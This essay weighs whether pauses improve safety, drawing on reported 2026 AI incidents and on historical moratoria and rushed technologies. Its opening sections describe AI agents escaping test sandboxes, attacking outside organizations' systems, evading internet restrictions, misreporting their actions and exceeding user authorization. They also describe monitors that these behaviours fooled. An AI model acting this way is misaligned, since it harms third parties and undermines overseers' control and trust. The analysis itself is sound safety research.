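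Astra then did well in OpenAI's own tests. In one, designed after the Hugging Face attack, GPT-5.6 Sol without its usual safeguards tried to reach the surrounding security systems in 56 percent of trials, while Astra never tried. But OpenAI credits Astra's better behaviour to several long-running projects, some of which changed pretraining, so most of the improvement probably began before the pause. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* reports that the UK AI Security Institute found Astra more likely than Sol to carry out unauthorized attacks in the institute's simulations. The two sets of tests covered different situations. A company that spends a pause fixing the behaviour behind its last incident may make a model much safer in that situation without making it safer in another.

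### What Anthropic had missed

OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to search its own records. On 30 July, Anthropic reported three incidents in which Claude models had broken into outside organizations' systems during cybersecurity tests. A partner had built the tests and mistakenly left them connected to the internet. The UK AI Security Institute separately documented 19 unsanctioned actions while testing the two companies' models, most of them by Anthropic's Mythos 5, according to Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026).

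In mid-August, according to Axios, Anthropic still claimed that its guardrails prevented the kind of behaviour that might require a pause like OpenAI's. On 31 August it disclosed that it had paused outside cybersecurity evaluations of unreleased models, briefly paused internal ones, and paused higher-risk reinforcement learning (RL) environments for several weeks. Meanwhile, it built a monitor that blocks a model's attempt to leave a test before the action runs, moved its riskiest tests to stronger isolation, and asked outside testers to check that each test environment is sealed before they start. By the end of August most RL had resumed, but some environments were still awaiting human review.

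Anthropic was much more critical in a later assessment. Its pre-release audits had not detected misalignment this severe. The auditors had never tried a cybersecurity exercise that had no permitted solution and gave the model mixed signals about whether the exercise was real. Anthropic has since added such tests but expects that other gaps remain.

The company also missed a break-in when it searched about 141,000 records of model activity in July. In August, it found this fourth break-in, which dated from January, in records that the search had overlooked. It then scanned about 481 million records, had Claude review the 9.2 million that looked suspicious, and found nothing else as serious.

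Anthropic also withdrew part of its July explanation. It had described the incidents as closer to operational failures because the models kept writing that they were in a simulation. It later concluded that the models had been biased towards believing this, despite considerable evidence that the systems were real. When researchers reran Mythos 5 from points in the incident where this evidence was clearer, it still attacked unless the evidence was unambiguous.

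In a simulated version of the Mythos 5 incident, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80 percent of the time, compared with roughly 30 percent for the newer Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. Anthropic thinks better training environments explain the improvement, but it found no single root cause for the biased reasoning. One of its fixes was a new set of monitors that review a model's reasoning after the event. These would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because the model's reasoning led them to conclude, as the model had, that the systems were simulated. The monitors that block actions as they happen caught this behaviour reliably.

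### OpenAI's second pause

On 20 September, 23 days after OpenAI restarted its largest run, an agent in a training run got around its internet restrictions and questioned an outside chatbot. This was far less serious than breaking into a company, and OpenAI's monitors raised an alert after 15 minutes. But the run should have stopped automatically and didn't, and staff were confused about whether to stop it themselves. They stopped it about two and a half hours after a reviewer acknowledged the alert, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs*.

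The August repairs had therefore improved detection more than response. An escape to the internet presumably counted as a likely breach of a critical boundary, and if so, staff took about five times as long to respond as the rule allowed. OpenAI's safety case for the run had relied on the incorrect assumption that the model couldn't reach the live internet and the correct assumption that monitors would notice if it did.

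OpenAI permanently stopped the run, even though the training was already correctly penalizing the behaviour. It then paused all other training, evaluation and tool use of its most capable models until it had confirmed that the gap was closed and had tested its defences again by attacking them. During the pause, it also published *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, which argues that developers should have structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier RL run. The company calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star", a goal rather than a finished requirement.

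OpenAI resumed training on 1 October. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* quotes the company as saying the pause lasted 11 days. That count starts on the day of the incident, but OpenAI decided on the wider pause later, so most of the work probably stopped for less than 11 days.

During those days, OpenAI had teams of AI agents try to break out of its research environments. The agents found previously unknown flaws in software OpenAI used and mistakes in how it had set up its own services. Some of these let agents escape their test environments, reach the live internet or communicate when they should have been isolated. OpenAI says it fixed the weaknesses before resuming, and that it found no easy way agents could have reached the internet while hiding their activity from its monitors.

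OpenAI resumed on stricter terms. It now trains frontier models on a stored copy of web material, without live internet access. The restriction will remain until better safeguards "justify broader internet access", but OpenAI hasn't explained what those safeguards would be, according to Engadget's *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training*.

The September condition for resuming work was better than the August one because it required people to try to break the repairs first. But OpenAI had also attacked its own environments during the summer pause, and those attempts missed many flaws. If a second search finds several serious flaws in 11 days, a third would probably find more.

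Two teams can estimate how many flaws remain by searching separately. If one team finds 20 flaws, the other finds 10, and only two are on both lists, the second team has found a tenth of what the first found. It has therefore probably found about a tenth of all the flaws, which makes about 100 in total. If eight are on both lists, the same reasoning gives a total of 25, of which the teams have already found 22. This method tends to underestimate the total, because both teams find the easy flaws. A pause could end when the two lists nearly match, which would be more informative than a fixed date.

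Two outside organizations, METR and Redwood, examined part of OpenAI's system. Their pilot review, published on 22 October, reported several new weaknesses, including one that could have let agents take hundreds of actions without being monitored. OpenAI told the reviewers it had since fixed every weakness that affected its production safeguards, but they had not verified the fixes, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

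### A model that OpenAI didn't release

During the second pause, OpenAI also shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. This was not the model involved in the September incident. In internal tests, Astra was more deceptive than its predecessor, sometimes misreporting what it had done, and it did more than users had authorized without asking them. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, told the Wall Street Journal that the model "didn't quite meet the bar". *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) also quotes Jain as saying that there is always a trade-off in safety and alignment. The model had become less "lazy" about difficult tasks, but a model that doesn't give up easily may also keep going when it should ask for permission.

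This is a clear example of care, because OpenAI tested a product, disliked what it found and changed its decision. But the tests came before the delay, so the delay didn't cause the care. Somebody comparing companies' speed with their care might wrongly conclude from this case that slowing down had made OpenAI careful. The other pauses also began after somebody had noticed a problem, so only what people did after stopping can show whether the extra time led to more care.

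OpenAI expects to use GPT-6.1 Astra as the basis for further RL training and to study what caused its faults, according to InfoCity's *OpenAI откладывает выпуск модели GPT-6.1 Astra из-за опасений по поводу безопасности* (2026). On 18 November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) still cited it as an example of a model the company had held back. By then, OpenAI required a safety review before a model could move from research to internal use, or from internal use to customers. It acknowledged that its new requirements slow releases.

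### Did the extra time do the work?

The strongest evidence that time itself helped is Anthropic's reassessment of its incidents. The company did its first analysis quickly so that it could disclose the incidents soon. With more time, it ran new experiments on the same incidents and reached a less flattering conclusion. The April freeze and the September search also suggest that time helped, because in both cases people found faults that had remained despite their normal work.

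But having time was often not enough. The records of the January break-in existed for about seven months before Anthropic found them, and nothing suggests that the delay was due to a shortage of days. The company began its search because OpenAI had disclosed an attack. OpenAI likewise believes, from later testing, that the safeguards it already used in its public products would have prevented the Hugging Face attack. It didn't need a pause to invent them. (Testers do switch off some safeguards on purpose, to learn what a model can do, so the remedy isn't as simple as leaving everything on.)

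That suggests the incidents mattered a lot because people learned from them where to look, and the pauses gave them time to act on it. Anthropic's spring repairs partly contradict this, since they began three months before the July disclosures, prompted by a warning from the company's own monitors and security staff rather than by a public failure. The spring effort was also weakest in the outside evaluations, which no warning had covered. A pause without good monitoring might therefore achieve little, because people would spend it on the problems they already knew about.

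A pause also reduces risk while it lasts, even if nobody learns anything from it. While OpenAI's risky runs were stopped, they couldn't cause an attack. A company that kept the same runs going while it repaired its defences might make the same repairs but have another accident before it finished.

A less generous interpretation is that both companies repaired too little. OpenAI resumed in August and had another escape within a month. Anthropic spent the spring on security and then discovered break-ins through a route it hadn't considered. But these incidents don't show that the repairs were useless. The September escape did much less harm than the July attack, and monitors detected it quickly. Better monitoring also uncovers more incidents, so the number of known incidents can rise even as the systems become safer. By late October OpenAI had told more than 100 organizations about unauthorized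 activity by its agents, which it found through both live monitoring and a review of past activity.

In one experiment that comes close to a comparison case, Anthropic researchers deliberately trained a model on 80 real training environments that it could cheat in. In simulations, that model broke out of its test environment, attacked outside systems and tampered with its own rewards. The same model before this training, and several of Anthropic's public models, misbehaved less. This supports the idea that removing bad environments, as the company did in April, makes models safer.

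The experiment doesn't show how much the April freeze achieved. Its model trained on environments chosen because a model could cheat in them, whereas Anthropic flagged a little over a tenth of the environments in its normal mix, and some of those were merely broken. Anthropic suspects that its quality control prevented worse incidents and that the remaining faults contributed to the incidents that did occur. Both claims are plausible, but a company could make the same claims after almost any partial repair.

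More independent investigations would help, provided the investigators are free to publish what they find. METR praised OpenAI for sharing more data than the July investigation needed. But a reader commenting on the LessWrong version of *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior* objected that the investigation wasn't independent at all, because OpenAI could redact the report and withdraw future access. Anthropic has since agreed to let METR investigate its four incidents for an initial eight weeks. METR is allowed to read records from outside the period of the incidents, and employees are allowed to tell it confidential information, so it could ask the people who made the April repairs what they would have done without the freeze.

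## What scientists and governments did with moratoria and postponements

A company that pauses its own work decides what to study in the meantime and when to start again. When a whole field stops or a government postpones a measure, different people make those decisions, and they may disagree about what the time is for. This section compares four cases: the moratorium on recombinant DNA in the 1970s, the American pause in funding for gain-of-function research, the AI pause that thousands of people requested in 2023 and didn't get, and the European Union's postponement of part of its AI law. In each case, it matters who was supposed to learn what, how they would learn it, whether they could act on it, and what changed.

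### Recombinant DNA, 1974 to 1976

In the early 1970s biologists learned to join DNA from different organisms and grow the result in bacteria. Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford, had planned to put DNA from a monkey tumour virus into *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. He held off after colleagues asked what would happen if the bacteria got out. In April 1974 he met with seven other scientists at MIT, and they decided to ask researchers everywhere to pause the most worrying experiments. According to Time's *Doomsday*, these involved animal tumour viruses or made bacteria more toxic or more resistant to drugs.

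Their letter, *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules*, appeared in *Science* that July. The signatories admitted that they had few data and were judging potential rather than proven risks. They asked the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main funder of American biomedical research, to appoint a committee to study the hazards and write guidelines, and they called for scientists from many countries to meet early in 1975. Many researchers protested, but everybody observed the moratorium, according to the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*.

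About 150 scientists met for four days in February 1975 at Asilomar, a conference centre in California. They had hardly any new evidence on whether modified bacteria could make people ill, because they had stopped the experiments most likely to provide it. They still agreed on how to proceed. In *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules*, Berg, Baltimore and colleagues (1975) recommended that researchers build containment into the design of every experiment and match its effectiveness as closely as possible to the estimated risk. They judged some experiments too dangerous to do with the facilities of the time.

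Physical containment ranged from ordinary good laboratory practice to sealed rooms with airlocks. Biological containment meant using bacteria too weak to survive outside the laboratory. NIH's June 1976 guidelines set four physical levels and three biological ones. At the middle biological level, no more than one bacterium in 100 million could preserve the foreign DNA outside the laboratory.

Roy Curtiss's laboratory in Alabama took about a year to breed a strain that weak. The strain was the clearest benefit of the delay, since it let researchers do some of the same experiments more safely. More staff wouldn't have sped up the breeding much, because the steps had to be done one after another.

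The best evidence about the hazard came later, once NIH had a suitable high-containment laboratory. NIH scientists put DNA from a mouse tumour virus into *E. coli*, gave the bacteria to mice, and found that the bacteria were far less infectious than the virus. NIH relaxed its guidelines in stages from 1979, and by the early 1980s most experiments needed no special approval. Berg and colleagues had written in 1975 that many of the hazards might prove less serious or less likely than they suspected.

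So people learned little about the danger while the experiments were paused, and much more once the experiments resumed under containment. This fits Gans's point that some harms show up only through use, although these experiments were small and took place in sealed rooms.

The encyclopedia entry *Asilomar Conference* credits the meeting with providing the model for NIH's guidelines, but calls the meeting's broader implications controversial. One criticism is that the scientists left the public out, although they were deciding about risks to everybody and had an obvious interest in getting back to work. Senator Edward Kennedy complained that they were making public policy in private. The organizers also kept biological weapons and the genetic alteration of human beings off the agenda. The summary statement mentions that large-scale use in industry, medicine and agriculture might cause serious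 problems, but leaves those problems for later.

The narrow agenda probably made it possible to agree in four days. Evidence from one city partly shows whether the public would have chosen differently. In 1976 Cambridge, Massachusetts, asked Harvard and MIT to hold off on the riskier experiments while a panel of residents heard evidence for several months. The panel let the work go ahead with some extra precautions. This suggests that the scientists' approach to containment was reasonable, but the residents, like the scientists, weren't deciding about weapons or human genes.

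Everyone had respected the moratorium, which was short and came when there was little money to be made. The rules that followed made some research harder, and competition tested whether scientists would comply. In 1977 a group at the University of California, San Francisco, racing to clone the rat insulin gene, used carrier DNA that NIH hadn't yet certified. A year later a Harvard team that wanted to clone human insulin had to fly to a British military laboratory to find strict enough containment. Genentech cloned it first by building the gene chemically, which put its work under lighter rules.

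In a study of Asilomar published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI, 2015), Katja Grace noted that people sometimes cite the conference as a case of scientists spotting a technology's dangers early and reducing the risk. The scientists certainly looked for dangers early, but it's harder to say that they reduced the risk, because later evidence suggests it was small. The moratorium is good evidence that delay leads to more care, but weak evidence that more care leads to better outcomes.

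### Gain-of-function research, 2014 to 2026

The gain-of-function research that worries people changes a virus so that it spreads more easily or causes worse disease. Its purpose is to learn which natural strains might become dangerous. In 2014, US government laboratories had several accidents, one of which may have exposed dozens of staff to live anthrax. None involved gain-of-function research, but they weakened confidence that laboratories could contain what they made. That October the government stopped new funding for experiments expected to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more dangerous, and asked scientists it already funded to pause such work voluntarily. The pause affected 21 projects, ten of which NIH later exempted.

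Officials planned how to use the time. NIH hired a company, Gryphon Scientific, to assess the risks and benefits, and a federal advisory board on biosecurity was to turn the results into recommendations. Gryphon's report ran to about a thousand pages. The company found too few records of human error in laboratories to estimate how often an accident would start an outbreak, so it mostly compared altered viruses with natural ones.

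A comparison like that doesn't settle whether to allow the work. If the natural virus has a yearly chance of causing an outbreak between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in a million, and an altered virus is ten times as risky, the altered virus has a chance between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100,000. Many people would forbid an experiment at 1 in 1,000 but allow it at 1 in 100,000. The pause lasted three years, long enough to start collecting the missing accident records, but the framework that ended it dealt with approving projects instead.

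In 2016 the advisory board concluded that only a small part of gain-of-function research was risky enough to need extra oversight. The health department adopted a review framework in December 2017, and NIH lifted the pause. Under the framework, a panel had to review any project that could reasonably be expected to create or use an enhanced pandemic pathogen before an agency could fund it. The panel would ask, among other things, whether a safer method could answer the same question.

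These are good questions, but the panel had reviewed only three projects by early 2023. Perhaps few proposals were dangerous enough to qualify. But the agencies that wanted to fund the research also decided which projects to refer, and the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, found that the health department hadn't made clear what "reasonably anticipated" meant. If an agency receives ten dangerous proposals and refers three of them, even a perfect panel can stop only those three.

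Neither side was satisfied. Marc Lipsitch, a Harvard epidemiologist, thought such experiments had done almost nothing to prepare for pandemics and might start one. Many virologists thought the pause had held up useful work and that existing laboratory rules were adequate. The three-year delay hadn't produced better accident data, which might have changed some minds.

After covid, the dispute became much more political. The Biden administration wrote a broader policy in 2024, due to take effect in May 2025. The day before it took effect, President Trump ordered a replacement within 120 days, and NIH began suspending or ending projects. The Congressional Research Service's *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety* noted that nobody could tell, until the new policy appeared, whether it would keep the old distinctions between types of risky research.

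The White House missed its own deadline for a policy on dangerous gain-of-function research. Bryce Nickels, a geneticist who had reviewed drafts as a contractor for NIH, told Reason (2025) that there was no practical reason for the delay. The policy came out on 28 July 2026, almost eleven months late. NIH's *Release of the U.S. Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) describes it as the first explicit federal ban on such research. The policy also restricts some research abroad.

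Cobb (2026) explains in *New Government-wide Policy on High-Risk Life Science Research* that officials must now judge a project by its possible consequences, where earlier rules relied on a limited list of pathogens. The change fixes a flaw, because a list can't include a virus that nobody has made yet, but it also makes decisions depend even more on the risk estimates that Gryphon couldn't supply.

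Within days, infectious-disease and biosafety experts raised the old objections again, warning that the ban could leave the country less prepared for outbreaks, according to Infection Control Today's *Can We Prepare for the Next Pandemic Without Studying Dangerous Pathogens?* (2026). In twelve years the government went from a pause to case-by-case review and then to a ban. It's hard to name a finding about laboratory accidents that explains either change, but the suspicion that covid came from a laboratory and a change of president explain more.

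### Six months without a pause

Alexander's complaint that nobody had planned what to do with the six months isn't quite fair to the 2023 open letter. *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (Future of Life Institute, 2023) asked companies and academics to use the pause to develop shared safety protocols that outside experts could audit, and to focus AI research on making existing systems safer and easier to interpret, as Fortune (2023) reported. It also called for new regulators, tracking of large computing clusters, watermarks on AI output, liability for harm and public money for safety research.

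Berg's letter also named people to do the work it called for. The 2023 signatories didn't say who would write the protocols or how anyone would know they were good enough. They also had no authority over the laboratories, whereas Berg and his colleagues were stopping their own experiments and asking others to do the same.

No company paused. Max Tegmark, who organized the letter, told The Guardian (2023) that he hadn't expected the letter to stop them, and blamed a "race to the bottom". Google was training Gemini, its rival to GPT-4, and in July Meta released Llama 2, which other developers could download. OpenAI said in April that it wasn't yet training GPT-5. By late September nobody had released a model clearly stronger than GPT-4, so a pause that everyone obeyed might have made little difference to what the public could use that year.

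Work started on a surprising amount of the list anyway. Britain set up a £100 million taskforce to study frontier models, and the taskforce later became the AI Safety Institute. In June the European Parliament added rules for the models behind chatbots to its version of the AI Act. In July seven American companies promised the White House that they would develop watermarks and have outsiders test their models before release. Four companies founded the Frontier Model Forum to share safety practices, and OpenAI promised a fifth of the computing power it had secured to a new team working on aligning superintelligence. Anthropic published its first policy linking safety measures to a model's capabilities three days before the six months ended.

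People made these plans while development continued at full speed, so they evidently didn't need a pause to start planning. Public attention, which both ChatGPT and the letter had increased, seems to have been enough. But most of the early results required little of the companies. They made promises that no court could enforce, and OpenAI broke up its new team within a year. Independent auditors and liability rules, which could have blocked a release or led to a lawsuit, didn't arrive in 2023. In March 2024, *The Pause Letter* (Aguirre, 2024) still described the AI race as out of control and unregulated.

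A real pause might have given the companies a reason to finish the protocols, particularly if they couldn't resume without them. But it might also have ended with the protocols unfinished, since six months is very short for writing technical rules. The European Union asked its standards bodies for technical rules in May 2023 and was still waiting for them three years later.

### More time for European rules

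The EU's AI Act treats some uses of AI as high-risk, including software that ranks job applicants, sets insurance prices or controls a medical device. Companies that sell such systems have to manage the risks, keep records and let people oversee the system. These duties were to start on 2 August 2026, or a year later for AI built into products such as lifts and toys. On 27 July 2026, six days before the first deadline, an amending law came into force that postponed the first date to 2 December 2027 and the second to 2 August 2028.

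The postponement delays the required safeguards while letting companies keep selling the same systems, which is roughly the reverse of a differential slowdown. It doesn't affect the Act's separate rules for general-purpose models, which have applied since August 2025.

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) gives two main reasons for the postponement: the technical standards were late, and so were the national authorities that would enforce the duties. A company that follows an official standard can presume it complies with the part of the law the standard covers. Without standards, each company would have to work out for itself what a word like "robust" requires.

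| What companies were waiting for | First deadline | State in autumn 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Technical standards | April 2025 | One in force, the rest in development |
| National authorities | August 2025 | Settled in 11 of 27 countries, provisional in 10, missing in 6 |
| Guidelines on which systems are high-risk | February 2026 | A draft, with the final version planned for the end of the year |

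The standards bodies missed their first deadline and then a second, in August 2025, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline its researchers have since updated. The only standard in force, EN 18286, dates from October 2026 and covers quality management, meaning how a company organizes and documents its work. CEN-CENELEC, which wrote it, claims in *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) that it "changes everything". The standards on risk management, cybersecurity and the logging of what a system does are still to come, and they will have more to do with whether a system is safe.

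*Ευρώπη* (2026), a Greek report by Οικονομικός Ταχυδρόμος that draws on Politico, lists Austria, Belgium, Bulgaria, Croatia, Slovakia and Hungary as the countries without any authority. Sergey Lagodinsky, a German member of the European Parliament, has asked the European Commission to take formal action against governments that miss their obligations. Estonia's minister for digital affairs partly blames her country's delay on the EU, which was amending its AI laws (ERR News' *European Commission demands Estonia quickly develop AI supervision framework*). If other governments also delayed because the laws were being amended, the postponement helped cause the delays that were supposed to justify it.

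According to *Digital omnibus on AI*, a summary by the law firm CMS, the Commission had first proposed that the duties start six or twelve months after it confirmed that standards or other guidance were ready, with December 2027 and August 2028 as the latest possible dates. If it had confirmed this in January 2027, the duties for hiring software would have begun that July. The final law instead sets those latest dates as the fixed start dates. Companies can plan around them, and Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) advises them not to count on another extension.

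With a fixed date, protection doesn't start any sooner if the standards are finished early. Lawmakers can also move a fixed date, and they have already moved this one. A linked date, however, could have let companies whose engineers sit on the standards committees gain several months by working slowly.

The delay will also have effects after it ends, because a system that goes on sale before the new date is exempt until its design changes significantly. The exemption also covers later copies of the same model. A firm could start selling a program that ranks job applicants in November 2027 and keep selling it unchanged for years, although systems meant for public authorities have to comply eventually. Most software changes often, so the exemption may not last long, but every extra month of delay exempts more systems.

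By late November 2026, less than four of the sixteen extra months had passed, so it is too early to call the postponement a failure. Germany now has its enforcement framework, and more standards may follow in 2027. But the Commission has until 2 September 2027 to explain how companies should monitor high-risk systems after selling them. If it takes until then, companies will have only three months to prepare.

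### Who could end the delay, and who was losing by it

| Case | Who was to learn what | Power to act on it | What changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recombinant DNA | Biologists, at a conference and on an NIH committee: how much containment each experiment needed | NIH could withhold funding | Graded rules, later relaxed as evidence came in |
| Gain-of-function research | A contractor and an advisory board: whether the benefits justified the risks | The government could withhold funding, but agencies chose which projects to refer | A panel that reviewed three projects in about five years, then a ban |
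| The 2023 letter | Companies and outside experts: shared safety protocols | None over the companies | Promises and new public bodies, without a pause |
| The EU's postponement | Standards bodies and governments: how to apply the law | Full legal power from a fixed date | One standard and 11 settled authorities so far |

The recombinant DNA case went best, and one likely reason is that the delay hurt the same people who could end it. Berg and his colleagues wanted to do the experiments they had stopped, and they could restart them by agreeing on how to do so safely. Anthropic's exit criteria in the spring of 2026 put its product teams in a similar position.

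In the other cases, the incentives were different. The gain-of-function pause hurt virologists, but they couldn't end it, and the officials who could lost little by waiting. In Europe, a company that sells hiring software may prefer the standards to be late, and a government that hasn't named an authority faces no obvious consequences.

People also have to be able to answer the question in the time available. The biologists at Asilomar didn't know how dangerous their bacteria were, so they asked how to contain them, which they could work on immediately. The gain-of-function assessment needed accident records that didn't exist. The 1976 guidelines could be tightened or loosened later if the early judgment of the risk proved wrong.

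These explanations are plausible, but recombinant DNA research was an easy case in several other ways. The field was small, one agency funded much of the American work, and there was little money to be made from it at first. The hazard also appeared smaller than scientists had feared. Scientists are happy to relax rules that get in their way, but nobody knows whether they would have tightened them as readily if the mice had fallen ill. Frontier AI involves rich companies and several governments, and there has been a good deal of worrying evidence about its hazards so far.

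With four cases and one clear success, it's also too easy to find a feature that only the successful case has, even if by chance. Suppose somebody considers 20 features of a moratorium, each as likely to be present as absent and none having any effect. The chance that a given feature appears in the successful case and in none of the other three is 1 in 16. The chance that at least one of the 20 follows this pattern is about 72 percent.

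The four cases aren't a random sample either. Asilomar is famous partly because people think it worked, and a moratorium that everyone ignored would be harder to find. The 2023 letter never produced a delay, and the EU delayed rules while development of the technology continued, so only two of the cases show what happens when people stop risky work. A better test would start from a list of every research moratorium since the 1970s, compiled by someone who didn't know how each had turned out.

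## Speed and safety in earlier technologies

The commenter who challenged Grace's post had studied the history of technology and found no trade-off between speed and good results. The comment named no cases. Haste contributed to several well-documented disasters, but people have also built some things very fast without making them noticeably more dangerous. Evidence from patent offices may help explain the difference, since cutting two hours from an examiner's work made decisions worse in a way that shortening the queue would not.

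### The Cutter vaccine

On 12 April 1955, researchers announced that Jonas Salk's polio vaccine was safe, and the US government licensed it the same day. Cutter Laboratories, one of the companies licensed to make it, had failed to kill the virus in some batches. Reports of new polio cases were circulating by 25 April, and Cutter recalled its vaccine two days later, according to DocsTeach's *Press Release Statement by the President about the Polio Vaccine Situation*. Gavi's *The Cutter Incident by Paul Offit* reports that people had received 380,000 doses before the recall.

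Ten people died in the Cutter incident. Gavi counts 164 people with severe, permanent paralysis, while Fitzpatrick (2006), in *The Cutter Incident*, gives 200. Estimates of the mild cases vary much more, from 40,000 (Fitzpatrick) to 70,000 (Offit, in *Companies Courts and Cutter Case*) to 220,000 (Gavi).

The polio vaccine's trial, the year before it was licensed, had involved 1.8 million children. But two manufacturers other than Cutter had made the vaccine for that trial, and three laboratories had checked every batch. After licensing, the government relied mostly on the companies' own tests. Bernice Eddy, who tested vaccines for the government, had already found live virus in samples from Cutter, but her warning never reached the committee that recommended the licence.

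A longer trial would therefore not have prevented the accident. The missing check was on each company's batches, and it would have taken weeks. The length of the delay matters because polio was paralysing more than 10,000 Americans in a typical year. Suppose the vaccine prevented 5,000 of those cases in its first year. A year's delay would have left 25 times as many people paralysed as Cutter's mistake did, but a delay of a few weeks in spring, before the summer polio season, would have left far fewer.

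### Challenger and the 737 MAX

NASA had years to deal with the flaw that destroyed the space shuttle Challenger on 28 January 1986. Rubber O-rings sealed the joints of the shuttle's booster rockets, and engineers had seen hot gas damage the rings as early as 1981. The evening before the launch, engineers at the company that made the boosters argued against flying in the cold weather, because cold rubber seals badly. NASA managers objected to this advice, and the company's managers overruled their engineers. The shuttle launched the next morning, and all seven astronauts died.

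The Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident found that NASA's own flight schedule had put the agency under pressure. NASA flew nine missions in 1985, planned 15 for 1986 and wanted 24 a year by 1990, although its two simulators could train crews for only 12 to 15. It was also so short of spare parts that technicians took 45 from other shuttles to get Challenger ready. The commission questioned the people involved and found no evidence that anybody outside NASA had pressed for the launch, though *What Caused the Challenger Disaster?* (Teitel, 2018) mentions public pressure.

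This pace left too little time to learn from each flight. NASA held the formal readiness review for Challenger while the previous shuttle was still in orbit. Four days later, inspectors finished examining that shuttle's boosters and reported more O-ring damage. The manager in charge of brakes didn't learn how badly that shuttle's brakes were damaged until two days after Challenger was lost.

A delay of a few days would have given NASA those results and perhaps warmer weather. But NASA had known about the O-ring problem for years and kept flying, so after a short delay the accident might have happened on another cold morning. After the accident, the shuttles stayed on the ground for 32 months while engineers redesigned the joint, and no O-ring destroyed a shuttle again. In 2003, however, NASA lost Columbia to falling foam, another fault it had come to accept because earlier flights had survived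 it.

Boeing took more than five years to develop the 737 MAX, which doesn't suggest much haste, but it was trying to keep up with a new Airbus model, keep costs down and avoid extra training for pilots. It had promised Southwest Airlines $1 million off each aircraft if pilots needed simulator training. *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), written by the Democratic staff of the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, describes several occasions on which these goals put passengers at risk.

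The Boeing 737 MAX had new software, called MCAS, that could push the nose down automatically. It relied on a single sensor, and most pilots didn't know it existed. When it activated by mistake in a simulator, one of Boeing's own test pilots took more than ten seconds to respond, compared with the four seconds assumed in federal guidelines, and judged the result catastrophic. A Boeing employee authorized to act for the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) raised concerns about faulty sensor data in 2016, but didn't pass them on to the agency.

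On 28 October 2018, a faulty sensor triggered the software on a Lion Air flight. A third pilot, who happened to be in the cockpit, told the crew which switches would turn it off, and they landed safely. The captain reported several warnings to the mechanics but didn't mention the switches. The next day a new crew had the same fault on the same aircraft, which crashed, killing all 189 people on board.

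After the first 737 MAX crash, the FAA estimated that without a fix the aircraft would have about 15 fatal crashes over the fleet's lifetime. It let the MAX keep flying while Boeing worked on the software. The second crash came less than five months after the first and killed 157 people. The FAA grounded the MAX three days later, after China, the European Union and Canada had already acted. The grounding lasted 20 months, though many people had expected a quick software repair, and investigators found further faults in that time.

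### Reactors that grew too fast

American utilities bought nuclear reactors faster than anyone could learn from them. In 1963 General Electric offered to build a complete 515-megawatt plant at Oyster Creek, New Jersey, for a fixed $66 million. It expected to lose money but hoped to create a market, according to an official history by the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission. Utilities took such offers as evidence of what reactors would cost. In 1967 Philip Sporn, a former head of a large electricity company, described the rush that followed as the "great bandwagon market". Irvin Bupp and Jean-Claude Derian, who wrote *Light Water*, a history of these reactors, counted orders for 49 plants in 1966 and 1967, the Texas Observer (1979) reported.

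In the late 1960s, reactor designs grew from 500 megawatts to 1,000, although nobody had operated a unit much larger than 200. Engineers called this "design by extrapolation", and until the middle of the decade it had seemed to work for coal plants. By the time the first full-scale commercial reactors came into service, utilities had ordered another 70 gigawatts, or about 70 of the largest plants, according to *Innovation Pathway Study* (Gillespie, Johnson and colleagues, 2016). About half the utilities that bought a reactor bought only one, so they never applied what they learned to a second.

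The rush also slowed the reviews. Between 1965 and 1970 the regulators' caseload grew sevenfold and their staff grew by half, so each person had almost five times as many cases. The average review of a construction permit went from about a year to more than 18 months.

Safety research fell behind as well. Larger reactors give off more heat after they shut down, and by 1967 experts no longer believed that the containment building would always hold a melted core. Safety now depended on the emergency cooling system, which nobody had tested at full scale. The Atomic Energy Commission, which both promoted and regulated nuclear power, had planned a test reactor for years but diverted money from it to a newer reactor type.

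In small-scale tests in Idaho in 1970 and 1971, about 90 percent of the emergency cooling water escaped through a break in the pipe without reaching the core. The model core was 9 inches long, compared with 144 inches in a power reactor, so the tests didn't show that real systems would fail. But before the tests, by the end of the 1960s, the Atomic Energy Commission had let builders start on 38 reactors bigger than Oyster Creek. The commission tried to keep the test results quiet, even from the congressional committee that oversaw it, while it wrote interim rules.

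The rush to build reactors did mainly financial damage. A reactor at Three Mile Island partly melted in 1979, but the containment building held. Costs rose with each round of construction instead of falling, and people still disagree about why. Breakthrough Institute's *It's the Regulation, Stupid* blames regulation, while *Nuclear regulation*, a journal article, attributes the delays after 1974 to the utilities. Gillespie and colleagues blame longer construction times but can't say how much each cause contributed to the delays. Atomic Insights' *The History of Light Water Reactor Market Dominance* argues against Bupp and Derian that decades of operation have justified much of the early technical optimism. If so, the rush was worse for the buyers' finances than for safety.

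Rapid adoption may also have locked in an early choice of reactor. *Lessons from Early Experience in Reactor Development* (Allen, 1976) notes that planners chose the pressurized water reactor in 1953 because it promised reliable power soon, not cheap power in the long run. After utilities placed large orders for it and a similar design, the government began to phase out its research on both, along with the demonstration reactors that had tested alternatives. The alternatives had performed worse in those tests, so it's unclear whether slower adoption would have led to a different choice.

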